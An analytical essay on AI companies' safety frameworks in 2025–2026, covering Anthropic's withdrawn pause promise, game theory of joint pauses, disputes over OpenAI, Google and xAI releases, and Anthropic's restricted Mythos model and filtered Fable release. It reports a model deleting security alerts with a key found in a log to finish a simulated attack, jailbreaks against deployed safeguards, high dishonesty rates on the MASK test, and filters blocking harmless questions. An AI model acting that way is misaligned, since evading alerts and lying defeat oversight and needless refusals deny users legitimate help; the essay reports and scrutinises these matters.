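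None of these documents can stop a release. Anthropic could publish a report concluding that its model poses a serious risk, attach a reviewer's objections, and release the model anyway. The policy remains voluntary, and Anthropic addresses its legal duties in a separate compliance document.

### When Anthropic would still delay

The competitor clause has become a short appendix with three cases. In version 3.4, from July 2026, they read roughly as follows:

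- If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts only while it believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until it is at least as careful as they are.
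- If a single competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

The appendix doesn't cover the case that worries people most, in which a close competitor has weak safeguards, so Anthropic has no duty to wait if that happens. For cases outside the appendix, it says only that it "would strongly consider pausing", a line it added in April after readers asked for clarity. Anthropic can still choose to be cautious, as it did when it held back a model called Mythos, but nobody can accuse it of breaking this promise if it considers pausing and decides not to.

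The promises to delay also apply only to very capable models. A model is "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if the effective computing power behind the best models would normally grow ninefold in a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold. In July Anthropic clarified that the second test would not be met if AI tools only kept progress from slowing. It admitted that this threshold had been hard to define.

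### Why Anthropic gave it up

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the explanation that it would help nobody if Anthropic stopped training while its competitors raced ahead. The company's longer official account describes three problems that made one another worse.

It turned out to be hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic had hoped that when one did, the evidence would persuade governments and other companies to act. But in biology, its models soon passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

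The second problem was that governments had shifted their focus towards competitiveness and growth, and there had been little progress on safety in Washington. The third was that no company could meet the highest requirements alone. RAND says that meeting its top security standard, Level 5, is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its upper safety levels so loosely that it was sure to pass, but decided that this would undermine the policy's purpose.

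Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives his account of it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He had helped METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and began pushing for the change a month later.

Karnofsky says staff generally understood the next safety level to require protecting models against state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that within two years they would have a model capable enough to need that protection. He saw no way to have it ready by then without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down almost as much. Everyone involved therefore knew that concluding a model had reached that level could badly damage the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar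 pressure to judge the safeguards adequate, but he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

This is unusually good evidence because it comes from inside the company and is unflattering. It also shows a general weakness of self-regulation. The stricter the penalty a company sets for itself, the more pressure its own testers are under to reach a reassuring result. A company can relieve that pressure either by removing the penalty or by having someone else do the testing. Anthropic mostly removed the penalty. Karnofsky gives practical reasons for going slowly on outside review: it is new, a bad reviewer could do a lot of harm, and Anthropic's staff have so many friends in AI safety, and may donate so much to nonprofits in the field, that truly independent reviewers are hard to find.

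He also thinks the old policy worked best where its goals were achievable. He believes it led Anthropic to build much stronger defences against jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) for chemical and biological weapons than it would have otherwise. The work needed help from busy people all over the company, and a public goal got them to cooperate. He thinks this was mostly because missing a declared target would be embarrassing, and less because of the threat of a pause. If he is right, the roadmap may work about as well as the old policy did. But the jailbreak defences were built while that threat still existed, so we can't infer from them how staff behave without it.

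Karnofsky, the main author of the industry's most influential safety framework, does not rule out Anthropic pausing alone, and he has a private document on the circumstances that would justify it. But in the politics of early 2026, he expected a pause to make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist" while helping its rivals raise money and recruit. He concedes that he doesn't believe any frontier developer would pause or slow down significantly because of a policy like this, and he agrees with the statement that "We can't leave this up to the companies".

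### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Anthropic always had the right to revise the policy, but critics complain that its staff described it as more binding than that. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects some of the evidence. When someone objected that the policy didn't make clear when the company would pause, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the 2023 promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. Some also told him they were ready to pause if they couldn't secure their models against state-backed hackers.

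Hubinger maintains that he only said what the conditions for stopping were, and never said they couldn't change. That is fair if his words are taken literally, but someone who asks when a company will stop wants to know what it will do, and a condition that the company can rewrite when it is close to meeting it doesn't tell them. Karnofsky himself accepts that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic had made a binding promise, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

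Mowshowitz argues that people also relied on this impression when they decided whether to support Anthropic, and Habryka argues that it made working there socially acceptable for senior staff. Mowshowitz sees a pattern, because many people had earlier understood from Anthropic that it would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, and it then did. Hermle and Leicht predicted in 2024 how the promise to pause would turn out, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, wrote that he had never trusted the policy.

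Few of these critics wanted Anthropic to pause just because it had promised to. Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it but should not have published it in the first place. Mowshowitz thanked the company for admitting the change in advance, and promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever makes a long and costly pause. Sam Bowman of Anthropic conceded that the company had misjudged the political environment of 2026, but argued that the new commitments still have some value because outsiders can verify more of them.

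I.e. the quarrel is less about the decision than about what Anthropic's next promise is worth.

### Arguments that convince their author

The new policy calls for a "strong argument" where the old one called for particular safeguards. This suits a field in which nobody knows what safeguards future models will need. But a company can always write an argument that it finds convincing, particularly when the alternative is to stop. Mowshowitz describes the new standard as arguments that seem reasonable to Anthropic. Anthropic partly acknowledges the problem in the policy, which warns that developers may disagree widely about what good risk assessment is and says that ideally third parties would decide which arguments are adequate. Until they do, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide.

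GovAI's researchers began with a rather negative view of version 3.0 and grew more positive as they studied it. They think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking it would have drawn public attention that an alarming Risk Report won't. But they had never thought a pause was likely, so they prefer an honest policy to one that Anthropic would have avoided following by arguing that its models added little to the danger.

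GovAI also found real improvements. No other frontier developer had explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way, or covered internal models like this. The roadmap has concrete near-term goals, whereas the old upper safety levels had hardly any content. The promise to match a competitor's better safeguards could lead companies to copy one another's good ideas. But Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact. GovAI suggests that it could have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals, or required the board's approval for every model above a certain level, neither of which depends on what rivals do. GovAI also worries that other companies will copy Anthropic's retreat but not its reports. It argues that if Anthropic really believes the problem is competition, it should be lobbying harder for rules that bind everyone.

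### Two labs and a pause

A simple game theory example shows how far the argument about competition holds. Suppose two labs must each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to pause or continue. The numbers are invented and show how much each lab values each outcome, with Lab A's first.

| | Lab B pauses | Lab B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Lab A continues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

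If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by continuing. If B continues, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by continuing. Continuing is better for A either way, and the same goes for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both continue and get 1 each, though each would get 3 if both paused.

Now suppose a regulator imposes a fine of 2 on any lab that continues. Continuing while the other lab pauses is then worth 4 − 2 = 2, less than the 3 for pausing. Continuing while the other lab continues is worth 1 − 2 = −1, less than the 0 for pausing alone. Pausing is now better whatever the other lab does, so both labs pause and get 3. Any fine above 1 would have the same effect.

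However, the fine has to apply to both labs. Anthropic's old promise was like a fine that one lab imposes on itself, except that the penalty was embarrassment. If only A faces the fine, A pauses and gets 0, while B continues and gets 4. This is Anthropic's argument against the promise, and it is correct within this game.

The case is weaker if winning alone is worth only 2, perhaps because a lab that races ahead with an unsafe model is likely to suffer from it too. If B pauses, A now gets 3 by pausing and 2 by continuing, so it should pause. If B continues, A should still continue, since 1 is better than 0. Neither lab has a reason to cheat on a joint pause, so no fine is necessary. Each lab only needs to be confident enough that the other will pause. If A thinks that B will pause with probability p, pausing is worth 3p on average and continuing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1, so pausing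 is better when p is above one half.

This gets harder with more labs. Suppose A has four rivals, and any one of them can spoil the pause by continuing. If each is 90% likely to pause, independently of the others, the chance that all four do is about 66%, and A should pause. If each is only 80% likely to pause, the chance falls to about 41%, and A should continue.

### Which game the companies are in

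Anthropic's policy calls the situation a collective action problem, which suggests the first table. Karnofsky does not think of the race as a coordination problem. He strongly believes that it wasn't a prisoner's dilemma in early 2026, because some companies not far behind the leaders would see any lone pause "as an opportunity rather than a warning". This may mean that those companies don't much want a joint pause either. If a joint pause is worth only 1 to such a company and winning alone is worth 4, a fine of 2 won't stop it from breaking the pause, since continuing still gets it 2. Only a larger penalty would stop it, even if it were assured that the others would pause.

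The 0 for pausing alone also seems too low for a short pause. OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning in August 2026 without waiting for anyone, and it remained a leading developer. If pausing alone is worth more than 1, a lab should pause even while its rival continues. Karnofsky was worried about pauses that could last years, for which 0 may be about right. A company with a clear lead can also pause for a while without falling behind, which is why Anthropic still promises to do so in that case.

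The 4 a company assigns to winning the race depends on how dangerous it thinks AI is. The more it fears that an unsafe model would harm everyone, the less it should value winning with one. A safety identity can have the opposite effect. A company that trusts itself more than its rivals will think the world is better off if it wins, and worse off if it stops and they don't. It may then value winning at 4 and pausing alone at 0 without being greedy. If two labs each trust themselves more than the other, they are back in the prisoner's dilemma.

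Some AI companies might keep to a joint pause if they trusted the others to do the same, and some would probably need a penalty. A voluntary promise can help with the first group, but one close competitor from the second is enough to make the pause fail.

### Offers to pause together

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, all said they would support a pause if others joined. If they meant it, they are describing the second game, in which a lab that trusts its rivals has no reason to cheat. But a lab in the first game would have reason to say the same thing, because it gains when its rivals pause, so the statements are weaker evidence of these companies' intentions than they seem.

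Support for a pause "if others join" is also not quite a promise to pause, and it leaves most of the terms open. "Others" could mean three American companies or every capable developer, including the Chinese ones. A pause could cover new training runs, public releases or the internal use of models for research, and a company that stopped only releases could keep improving its models in private. Somebody would also have to decide what starts the pause, how long it lasts and what evidence ends it.

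Anthropic's appendix is more specific than that, since it names the models it covers and says that Anthropic will delay. But the delay depends on strong evidence about every relevant competitor, and Karnofsky says such evidence is very hard to get, especially for models that a company is still training or using only internally. A company could publicly join a pause and keep training, and so far nobody is responsible for checking.

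## Three releases in which the company judged its own rule

A company that writes its own safety rule usually also decides what the rule means, which can do harm when the meaning is unclear and much depends on it. Between August 2025 and February 2026, xAI, OpenAI and Google each released a model that seemed to conflict with one of the company's own rules, and each company settled the question in its own favour. Gallagher makes the case against all three in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks companies' safety policies. The group has publicly accused OpenAI of breaking the law, which makes it a party to these disputes, so the companies' own documents are a better guide wherever they cover the point.

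### OpenAI and a condition in the wrong column

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software and can work on long tasks. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity. Under the company's 2025 framework, a High model removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by carrying out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target.

OpenAI set out the consequences in a table, with one column for the risk and another for the required safeguards. For a High cyber model, the safeguards column lists strong security, protection against misuse when outsiders get the model, and protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment". Misalignment here means the model itself doing harm that nobody asked for. The column lists no condition for the misalignment safeguard other than large-scale internal deployment.

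The risk column does mention one. OpenAI explained there that a model able to get past OpenAI's sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) and monitoring could leave the company unable to track any other danger. It prefaced this with "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", meaning the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

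OpenAI was already using GPT-5.3-Codex internally. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes an automated system that reviewed staff's use of Codex after the fact. A late review can't prevent harm, and OpenAI acknowledged that this one would not be adequate for a formal report on the safeguards for internal use. OpenAI also wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that every High cyber model needed internal safeguards. The company said it had meant to require them only when the model also had long-range autonomy, and that it would clarify this in future versions.

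The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating its own framework and therefore SB 53, the California law that since January 2026 has required large developers to follow their published frameworks. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI was confident it had complied. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, responded that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, found the potential violation especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. A company can choose its own plan and change it when it likes, as long as it follows the plan and doesn't lie about it.

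The critics have the better reading. The condition doesn't appear in the column of requirements, where a reader would look to learn what a rule requires. An appendix to the framework also supports the critics. It lists ways to show that a model is safe from misalignment, including showing, with tests of long-range autonomy, that the model can't act on its own. OpenAI would have had little reason to offer that option if the requirement had never applied to models without autonomy. The option makes sense on the critics' reading, because a High rating triggers the requirement and OpenAI can then meet it by showing that the model isn't autonomous.

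OpenAI's reading has some basis in the framework, though. The risk column gives the reason for the requirement, and a second table mentions a misalignment report under long-range autonomy. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside summary from April 2025, listed misalignment safeguards among the requirements for a High cyber model but qualified this with "probably". So at least one careful reader had doubts about the text ten months before anyone had a model to release under it.

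### The test OpenAI didn't have

The choice between the two readings matters less than the dispute suggests, because both require a good test of long-range autonomy. On the critics' reading, OpenAI could have met the requirement by showing that the model lacked this autonomy. On OpenAI's reading, the company had to know whether the model had it to tell whether the requirement applied. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it didn't have a good test. It relied on proxies, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy on these proxies and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result.

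OpenAI had been more careful about the cyber rating itself. It had no definitive proof that GPT-5.3-Codex was High, but the model passed the warning level on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests. In one, it succeeded at 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for its predecessor. OpenAI couldn't rule out that the model was High, so it treated it as High. It also couldn't rule out the autonomy capability with a test it trusted, but it treated the model as lacking that capability. If OpenAI had applied its cyber standard to autonomy, the model would have needed the safeguards on either reading of the framework.

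The evidence about what the model could do was mixed. According to OpenAI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on hard cyber tasks over tens of hours. In one simulated attack, the model set off so many alerts that the exercise blocked it from finishing. It then found a key in a log file, used the key to get into the alert system, deleted the alerts and completed the task. OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".

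On the other side, the security firm Irregular tested GPT-5.3-Codex on realistic multi-stage attacks, and it completed none of them. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reports that the model lost track of its work between stages and failed to adapt when its early assumptions turned out to be wrong. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that the model rarely deceived people covertly, although it scored close to the maximum when told to sabotage another model. OpenAI may well have been right that GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't run a serious attack alone, but outsiders can't tell whether the company reached that conclusion through a sound test or a lucky guess, and its framework was supposed to require the test.

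OpenAI also had to judge its own safeguards against misuse, which drew little criticism. Its paid testers found six jailbreaks that got past one layer of the defences on every sample request. The British government's AI Security Institute found another in about ten hours, which worked on roughly 78% of a set of forbidden requests when allowed up to 200 attempts. OpenAI still concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, partly because it thought such jailbreaks would be hard to find and partly because it could catch and ban the people using them. That may be right, but there was no number to check it against, so critics had no specific wording to dispute.

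The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The state's November lawsuit against OpenAI rests on other laws, so it may never resolve what the framework meant. OpenAI has since built a safeguard closer to what the critics wanted. It described monitors for its Astra model that read the model's reasoning during training, testing and use, and trigger a security response that can interrupt risky activity. The safeguard was therefore possible within months, though OpenAI might have had to delay GPT-5.3-Codex or restrict its internal use to have the safeguard ready for that model.

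### Google's seven days

The dispute over Google's release depended on a fact that only Google could check. Google's Frontier Safety Framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", according to Gallagher. On February 12, 2026, Google updated Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode in which the model reasons much more before answering. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. According to IT Brief UK, Google said the ARC Prize Foundation had verified the score.

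The two scores aren't directly comparable, because one comes from a mode that uses far more computing power on each question. Skill at abstract puzzles is also weak evidence of whether a model can help someone build a weapon. Even so, a jump of more than 50 points is hard to describe as immaterial, and Google apparently didn't claim that it was.

Instead, when the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model applied. When asked again, Google said that it had also done more safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week after the Deep Think update, with a model card (its name for a system card). *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms* (Swagath, 2026) described the upgraded Deep Think as the technical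 foundation of the new model. The Midas Project drew the obvious inference that people had been using an unannounced model for seven days while Google cited tests of its predecessor.

The new card gives Google a partial defence. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) says that 3.1 Pro is "based on" Gemini 3 Pro, so the spokesperson's first answer may have been true in a loose sense. The card also reports a full evaluation under the framework, "focusing on Deep Think mode". Because a full evaluation covers subjects from biology to AI research, Google may well have finished much of it before February 12. If so, Google tested the model on time and published late. But it would then be odd that its first answer relied on the old tests when it had newer and better ones.

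The results were mostly reassuring. The model stayed below Google's "critical capability level" in every area, and in cybersecurity Deep Think did considerably worse than the ordinary mode once Google accounted for the extra computing power it used. Still, Google would have missed some changes if it had relied on the old evaluation. The average score on a test of AI research tasks rose from 1.04 to 1.27. The new model also succeeded almost every time on three tests of whether a model understands its own situation, including how closely people are overseeing it, which no earlier model had done consistently.

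The missing week probably hurt nobody, but outsiders couldn't have known that on February 12. Google had done better with an earlier version of the same mode, which had its own document, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025). The rule's wording made the lapse easier, because it sets no number for a "material increase" and a company can avoid applying the phrase at all by deciding that an update isn't a new model.

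### xAI and the coding exemption

xAI can't blame unclear wording. On August 20, 2025, xAI (2025) published its Risk Management Framework, in which the condition for deploying a system was "maintaining a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". MASK is a test of whether a model lies under pressure. It first asks a neutral question to find out what the model believes, then asks again in a setting that pushes it to say something else. For example, a test might ask whether a certain medicine has side effects, then tell the model to play a salesman for the manufacturer and have a customer ask the same thing. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model holds a consistent belief and then contradicts it.

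Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a score of 71.9% and did not mention the 50% limit. xAI noted that the score was worse than that of its earlier model, Grok 4, and suggested that this might be partly due to its safety training, which teaches the model to answer anything that isn't clearly a request for help with a crime. xAI had built the model for coding and didn't expect people to use it widely as a general assistant, so it concluded that the result did not "currently pose serious concerns". It also argued that the model was weaker than Grok 4 in dangerous subjects such as biology and hacking.

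The argument about coding has some merit. MASK tests whether a model will lie in conversation, often while playing a role, and a programmer may not care whether a coding tool would lie in that setting. xAI might reasonably have written a different limit for coding models. But the framework applied the limit to "system deployment" without distinguishing between types of model, and xAI drew the distinction only after it had a model that failed.

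The same card also undermines the excuse. In it, xAI explained that it had run most of its usual safety tests on Grok Code Fast 1 because people could use it as a general-purpose chat model. Gallagher also points out that the limit is there to reduce the risk of losing control of AI, which is arguably greater when a model acts by itself than when it chats. A coding agent that falsely says it has run the tests is a more practical problem than a chatbot that gives a misleading sales pitch.

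xAI had a better defence available in its own framework. A closing passage allows that, for a particular type of release, the expected benefits "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". The example given is a model with dangerous hacking skills that goes only to trusted defenders. That clause is broad enough to swallow most of the rule, and xAI could have used it openly. It would then have had to say what the benefits were and why they outweighed the risk, and the card contains no such comparison.

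Four months later, in December, the company wrote a new framework to comply with California's law. xAI (2025) kept the 50% limit in the same words and added no exemption for coding models. If xAI really believed in August that the limit shouldn't apply to these models, the new framework was an opportunity to say so.

### Passing by a point

Grok 4.1 Thinking, a later xAI model, scored 49%, which Gallagher calls an honesty rate but evidently means as a dishonesty rate. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* reports a dishonesty rate for Grok 4 Fast of 47% when it reasoned before answering and 63% when it didn't. The rule doesn't specify a setting, so whether Grok 4 Fast met the limit depends on which one xAI counts.

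xAI broke no promise by releasing Grok 4.1 Thinking, because the model's score of 49% was within the 50% limit. The complaint is that the promise meant very little, since it allowed a model to lie almost half the time under pressure, a rate no employer would accept from a bookkeeper.

A model can also pass a single cut-off by chance. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a test has 1,000 questions and that a model's true dishonesty rate is 51%, just over the 50% limit. It will still score below 50% about 26% of the time. If a company tries three such versions of the model, each on a fresh set of questions, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.74³, or about 60%. This can happen without any cheating if the company keeps adjusting a model that fails and stops when it passes, as engineers normally do with a failing test.

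Scores can also change after publication. xAI dated its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) August 12 and corrected several of its results five days later, including the one for MASK. A correction of a point or two could change the verdict on a model that had passed by only one point. A better rule would require a model to pass by more than the margin of error, in every setting that users can choose, on questions that the developer hasn't seen.

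### What an outside adjudicator would have changed

Suppose that before release, each company had needed a ruling from an outside body with access to its documents and the authority to interpret its rule.

xAI's coding model would have been the easy case. The limit was 50% and the score was 71.9%, so the adjudicator would have needed about a minute. xAI could still have asked to use its clause on benefits, but it would have had to make the argument in advance to someone who could reject it. Or it could have trained the model to lie less, which it presumably knew how to attempt.

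In Google's case, the adjudicator would have needed access to internal records more than good judgement. It could have asked whether the updated Deep Think ran on the same trained model as Gemini 3 Pro, and when Google had run the new tests. Both are questions of fact that a few records should settle. If the tests were complete, Google could have published them on February 12. If they weren't, Google might have had to delay the launch by a week, which would have been worthwhile to know what it was releasing.

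OpenAI's case would have taken longer, and the ruling might have achieved less than the critics hope. An adjudicator that shared their reading would have told OpenAI to produce the safeguards, prove that the model lacked autonomy, or keep it out of large-scale internal use. But OpenAI's leadership approves amendments to the framework, so it could have quickly moved the condition into the right column instead. Anthropic made a much larger change of this kind in the same month, when it withdrew its promise to pause. The adjudicator would have forced OpenAI to make its change openly, before the release, when people could still object. That is an improvement, though it wouldn't have made the model any safer unless an objection had succeeded.

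An adjudicator would have changed nothing for Grok 4.1 Thinking, except perhaps by asking for a second run of the test. Adjudicators can hold a company to its rule but can't improve a weak one. The Midas Project makes much the same point about auditors, who will confirm that a company has met a standard even if the company designed it to be easy.

There is a reasonable case for letting companies interpret their own rules. They know what they meant, they understand the models, and nobody can foresee every situation when writing rules for a technology that changes this fast. A strict outsider might also punish the wrong things, because a company that tests less or discloses less gives critics nothing to quote. OpenAI got into trouble partly because it rated its model High without definitive proof and then admitted in print that its monitoring fell short. xAI published the 71.9% figure itself.

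But a company is a poor judge of what its own rule meant when the answer decides whether it can release a product. OpenAI's staff may sincerely remember intending the narrower rule, and they may have remembered it more easily because the model was ready. In contract disputes, courts have long dealt with this problem by reading an unclear term against whoever wrote it. If OpenAI had expected an adjudicator to do the same, it would have had a strong reason to fix the wording in 2025, when no release depended on it. Companies might respond to such a practice by promising less, which California's law largely allows because it lets each company choose the plan it must then follow.

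## Mythos and Fable: a model held back, released and suspended

xAI, OpenAI and Google each read a rule in the way that allowed a release. In April 2026 Anthropic went the other way and kept a finished model off the market, although no rule obliged it to. This is probably the best evidence so far that a frontier developer can restrain itself. But Anthropic released a guarded version of a similar model two months later, and three days after that launch the US government stepped in.

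### What Anthropic found in Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model that turned out to be extremely good at hacking. It could find unknown flaws in widely used software and work out how to exploit them, mostly without human help. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

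A bank and a criminal can both use this skill to find holes in the bank's systems. But the bank then has to write a fix, test it and install it on every machine, while the criminal needs only one machine that the bank hasn't reached yet. If everyone gets the tool on the same day, attackers have the advantage for a while.

Anthropic therefore gave the model to defenders first. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They could use it only for cybersecurity. By early June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and the company was adding about 150 organisations.

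Several independent observers thought Anthropic was right to restrict Mythos. The software developer Simon Willison titled his post *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026). In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi Mowshowitz compared the decision with OpenAI's 2019 delay in releasing GPT-2. OpenAI had acted on a general worry about what a text generator might do, whereas Anthropic had a long list of real software flaws.

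### No rule required it

Anthropic wrote in a footnote to its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The company had assessed the model for the dangers that the policy covers, which are chemical and biological weapons, models that act against their developers' wishes, and automated research, and concluded that the risk of catastrophe remained low. It covered hacking in a separate part of the card.

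Anthropic's separate compliance framework has two tiers of hacking risk. A model reaches the upper tier if it can run complete attacks alone and invent new methods as it goes. In June Anthropic placed Mythos 5, which scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview on most of the company's hacking tests, in the lower tier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the June models describes the additional safeguards as ones the company had "chosen" to deploy. The framework therefore seems unlikely to have obliged Anthropic to withhold the weaker Mythos Preview in April.

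So management made the choice, and it deserves credit for going further than its rules required. But this reflects badly on the rules, which would have let Anthropic sell the strongest hacking model it had ever tested. Anthropic didn't present its restraint as sufficient, and called it "alarming" that the world seemed to be heading for superhuman systems without stronger safety mechanisms across the industry.

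Anthropic held Mythos Preview back only from outsiders. Its own staff began using an early version widely on February 24, after the company's first required 24-hour review to check that a model wouldn't damage its systems. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause the same day. The timing may be a coincidence, since the policy rewrite had taken a year, but early signs in training had already suggested that the model would be very capable.

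### What the restraint cost

Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. A funding round in May valued the company at $965 billion, so the two sums together were about 0.01% of its value.

The larger cost to Anthropic was two months without general sales of its best model. It has published no estimate of the lost sales, which may be smaller than they look, because the company was short of computing power and probably couldn't have served Mythos Preview to everyone who wanted it in April. After their free credits ran out, partners were to pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of text) that they sent to the model and $125 per million that it produced. Fable 5, the public model that followed, cost $10 and $50, but Anthropic still planned to take it out of subscription plans after two weeks until it had enough capacity.

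### OpenAI's comparable model was already on sale

By April 30, anyone could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Willison (2026) noted that day that the UK's AI Security Institute had found it comparable to Mythos at finding security flaws. GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time on the institute's expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.5 was also the second model, after Mythos, to complete a simulated attack on a company network, although The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes that nobody was defending it. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that a smaller, cheaper model could do just as well with more help from its user.

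The gap between the two models was much larger in Anthropic's own tests. One of them, ExploitBench, divides the work of exploiting flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into 16 measurable steps. Mythos Preview averaged 9.90 steps and GPT-5.5 averaged 4.44. Anthropic may have got less out of a rival's model than OpenAI would have, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference. The models may have been about equal across the institute's tasks but unequal at the harder job of turning a flaw into a working exploit.

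These tests measure what a model can do, but they don't show how much an ordinary user could get past a developer's filters, so OpenAI may have released GPT-5.5 responsibly. But if the institute's comparison is the better guide, Anthropic's restraint kept this level of skill from the public only briefly. Anthropic's partners had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement, and GPT-5.5 was public within 23 days of it. That gave defenders perhaps two months alone with such a model. Anthropic had warned that these capabilities would soon spread.

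A two-month head start is still worth having if the partners used it well. The 10,000 flaws suggest they did, but a flaw stays dangerous until people install the fix, and we don't know how many attacks the head start prevented.

### Fable 5 and its filters

On June 9 Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which had the safeguards against hacking removed, while Fable 5 was available to everyone and had filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.

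The hacking filter works in two stages. A quick detector examines the model's internal activity in every conversation and sends anything suspicious to a second AI model, which helps decide whether to block the request. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, and tells the user. When Anthropic ran ExploitBench with the filter on, the filter caught 407 of 410 attempts.

Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that gets the model to help with a wide range of forbidden requests, and found none. The British institute made some progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic said from the start that somebody would probably find one eventually, and that it aimed to make the search slow and expensive.

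The filters also caught a lot of harmless questions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that when a journalist asked Fable 5 "What is protein?", the question triggered a switch to the weaker model. Most biology and chemistry requests triggered the same switch. Users were even angrier about a hidden limit on help with building rival AI models. Anthropic also changed its rules on keeping customers' data at the same launch.

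Anthropic said the filters affected fewer than 5% of sessions. Even at that rate, nearly all the sessions they flag could be harmless. As a made-up example, suppose 1,000 of 10 million sessions are malicious and the filters flag 4% of the total, or 400,000. Even if they catch every malicious session, the other 399,000 they flag are harmless. Looser filters would disrupt fewer harmless sessions but would probably miss some of the malicious ones.

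### What had changed in two months

The danger remained. Mythos 5 averaged 10.44 steps on ExploitBench, slightly more than Mythos Preview, and Fable 5 used the same underlying model.

The safeguards had changed a great deal. In April Anthropic had said it wanted to offer such models to everyone once it could block their most dangerous outputs, and that it would try new safeguards on a less risky model first. In the month before the June launch, it doubled the number of people working on safeguards by moving staff from other teams. The model it released had filters strict enough to irritate paying customers, which suggests it cared about more than sales.

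But competition probably affected the timing. GPT-5.5 was on sale, GPT-5.6 was on its way, and Anthropic and OpenAI were racing to go public. Dianne Penn of Anthropic told Nolan (2026) that the company wanted to make the model available safely "as soon as we could". Anthropic later explained that it chose a very broad biology filter because waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The filter let Anthropic launch sooner without accepting more risk, but it gave biologists a worse product.

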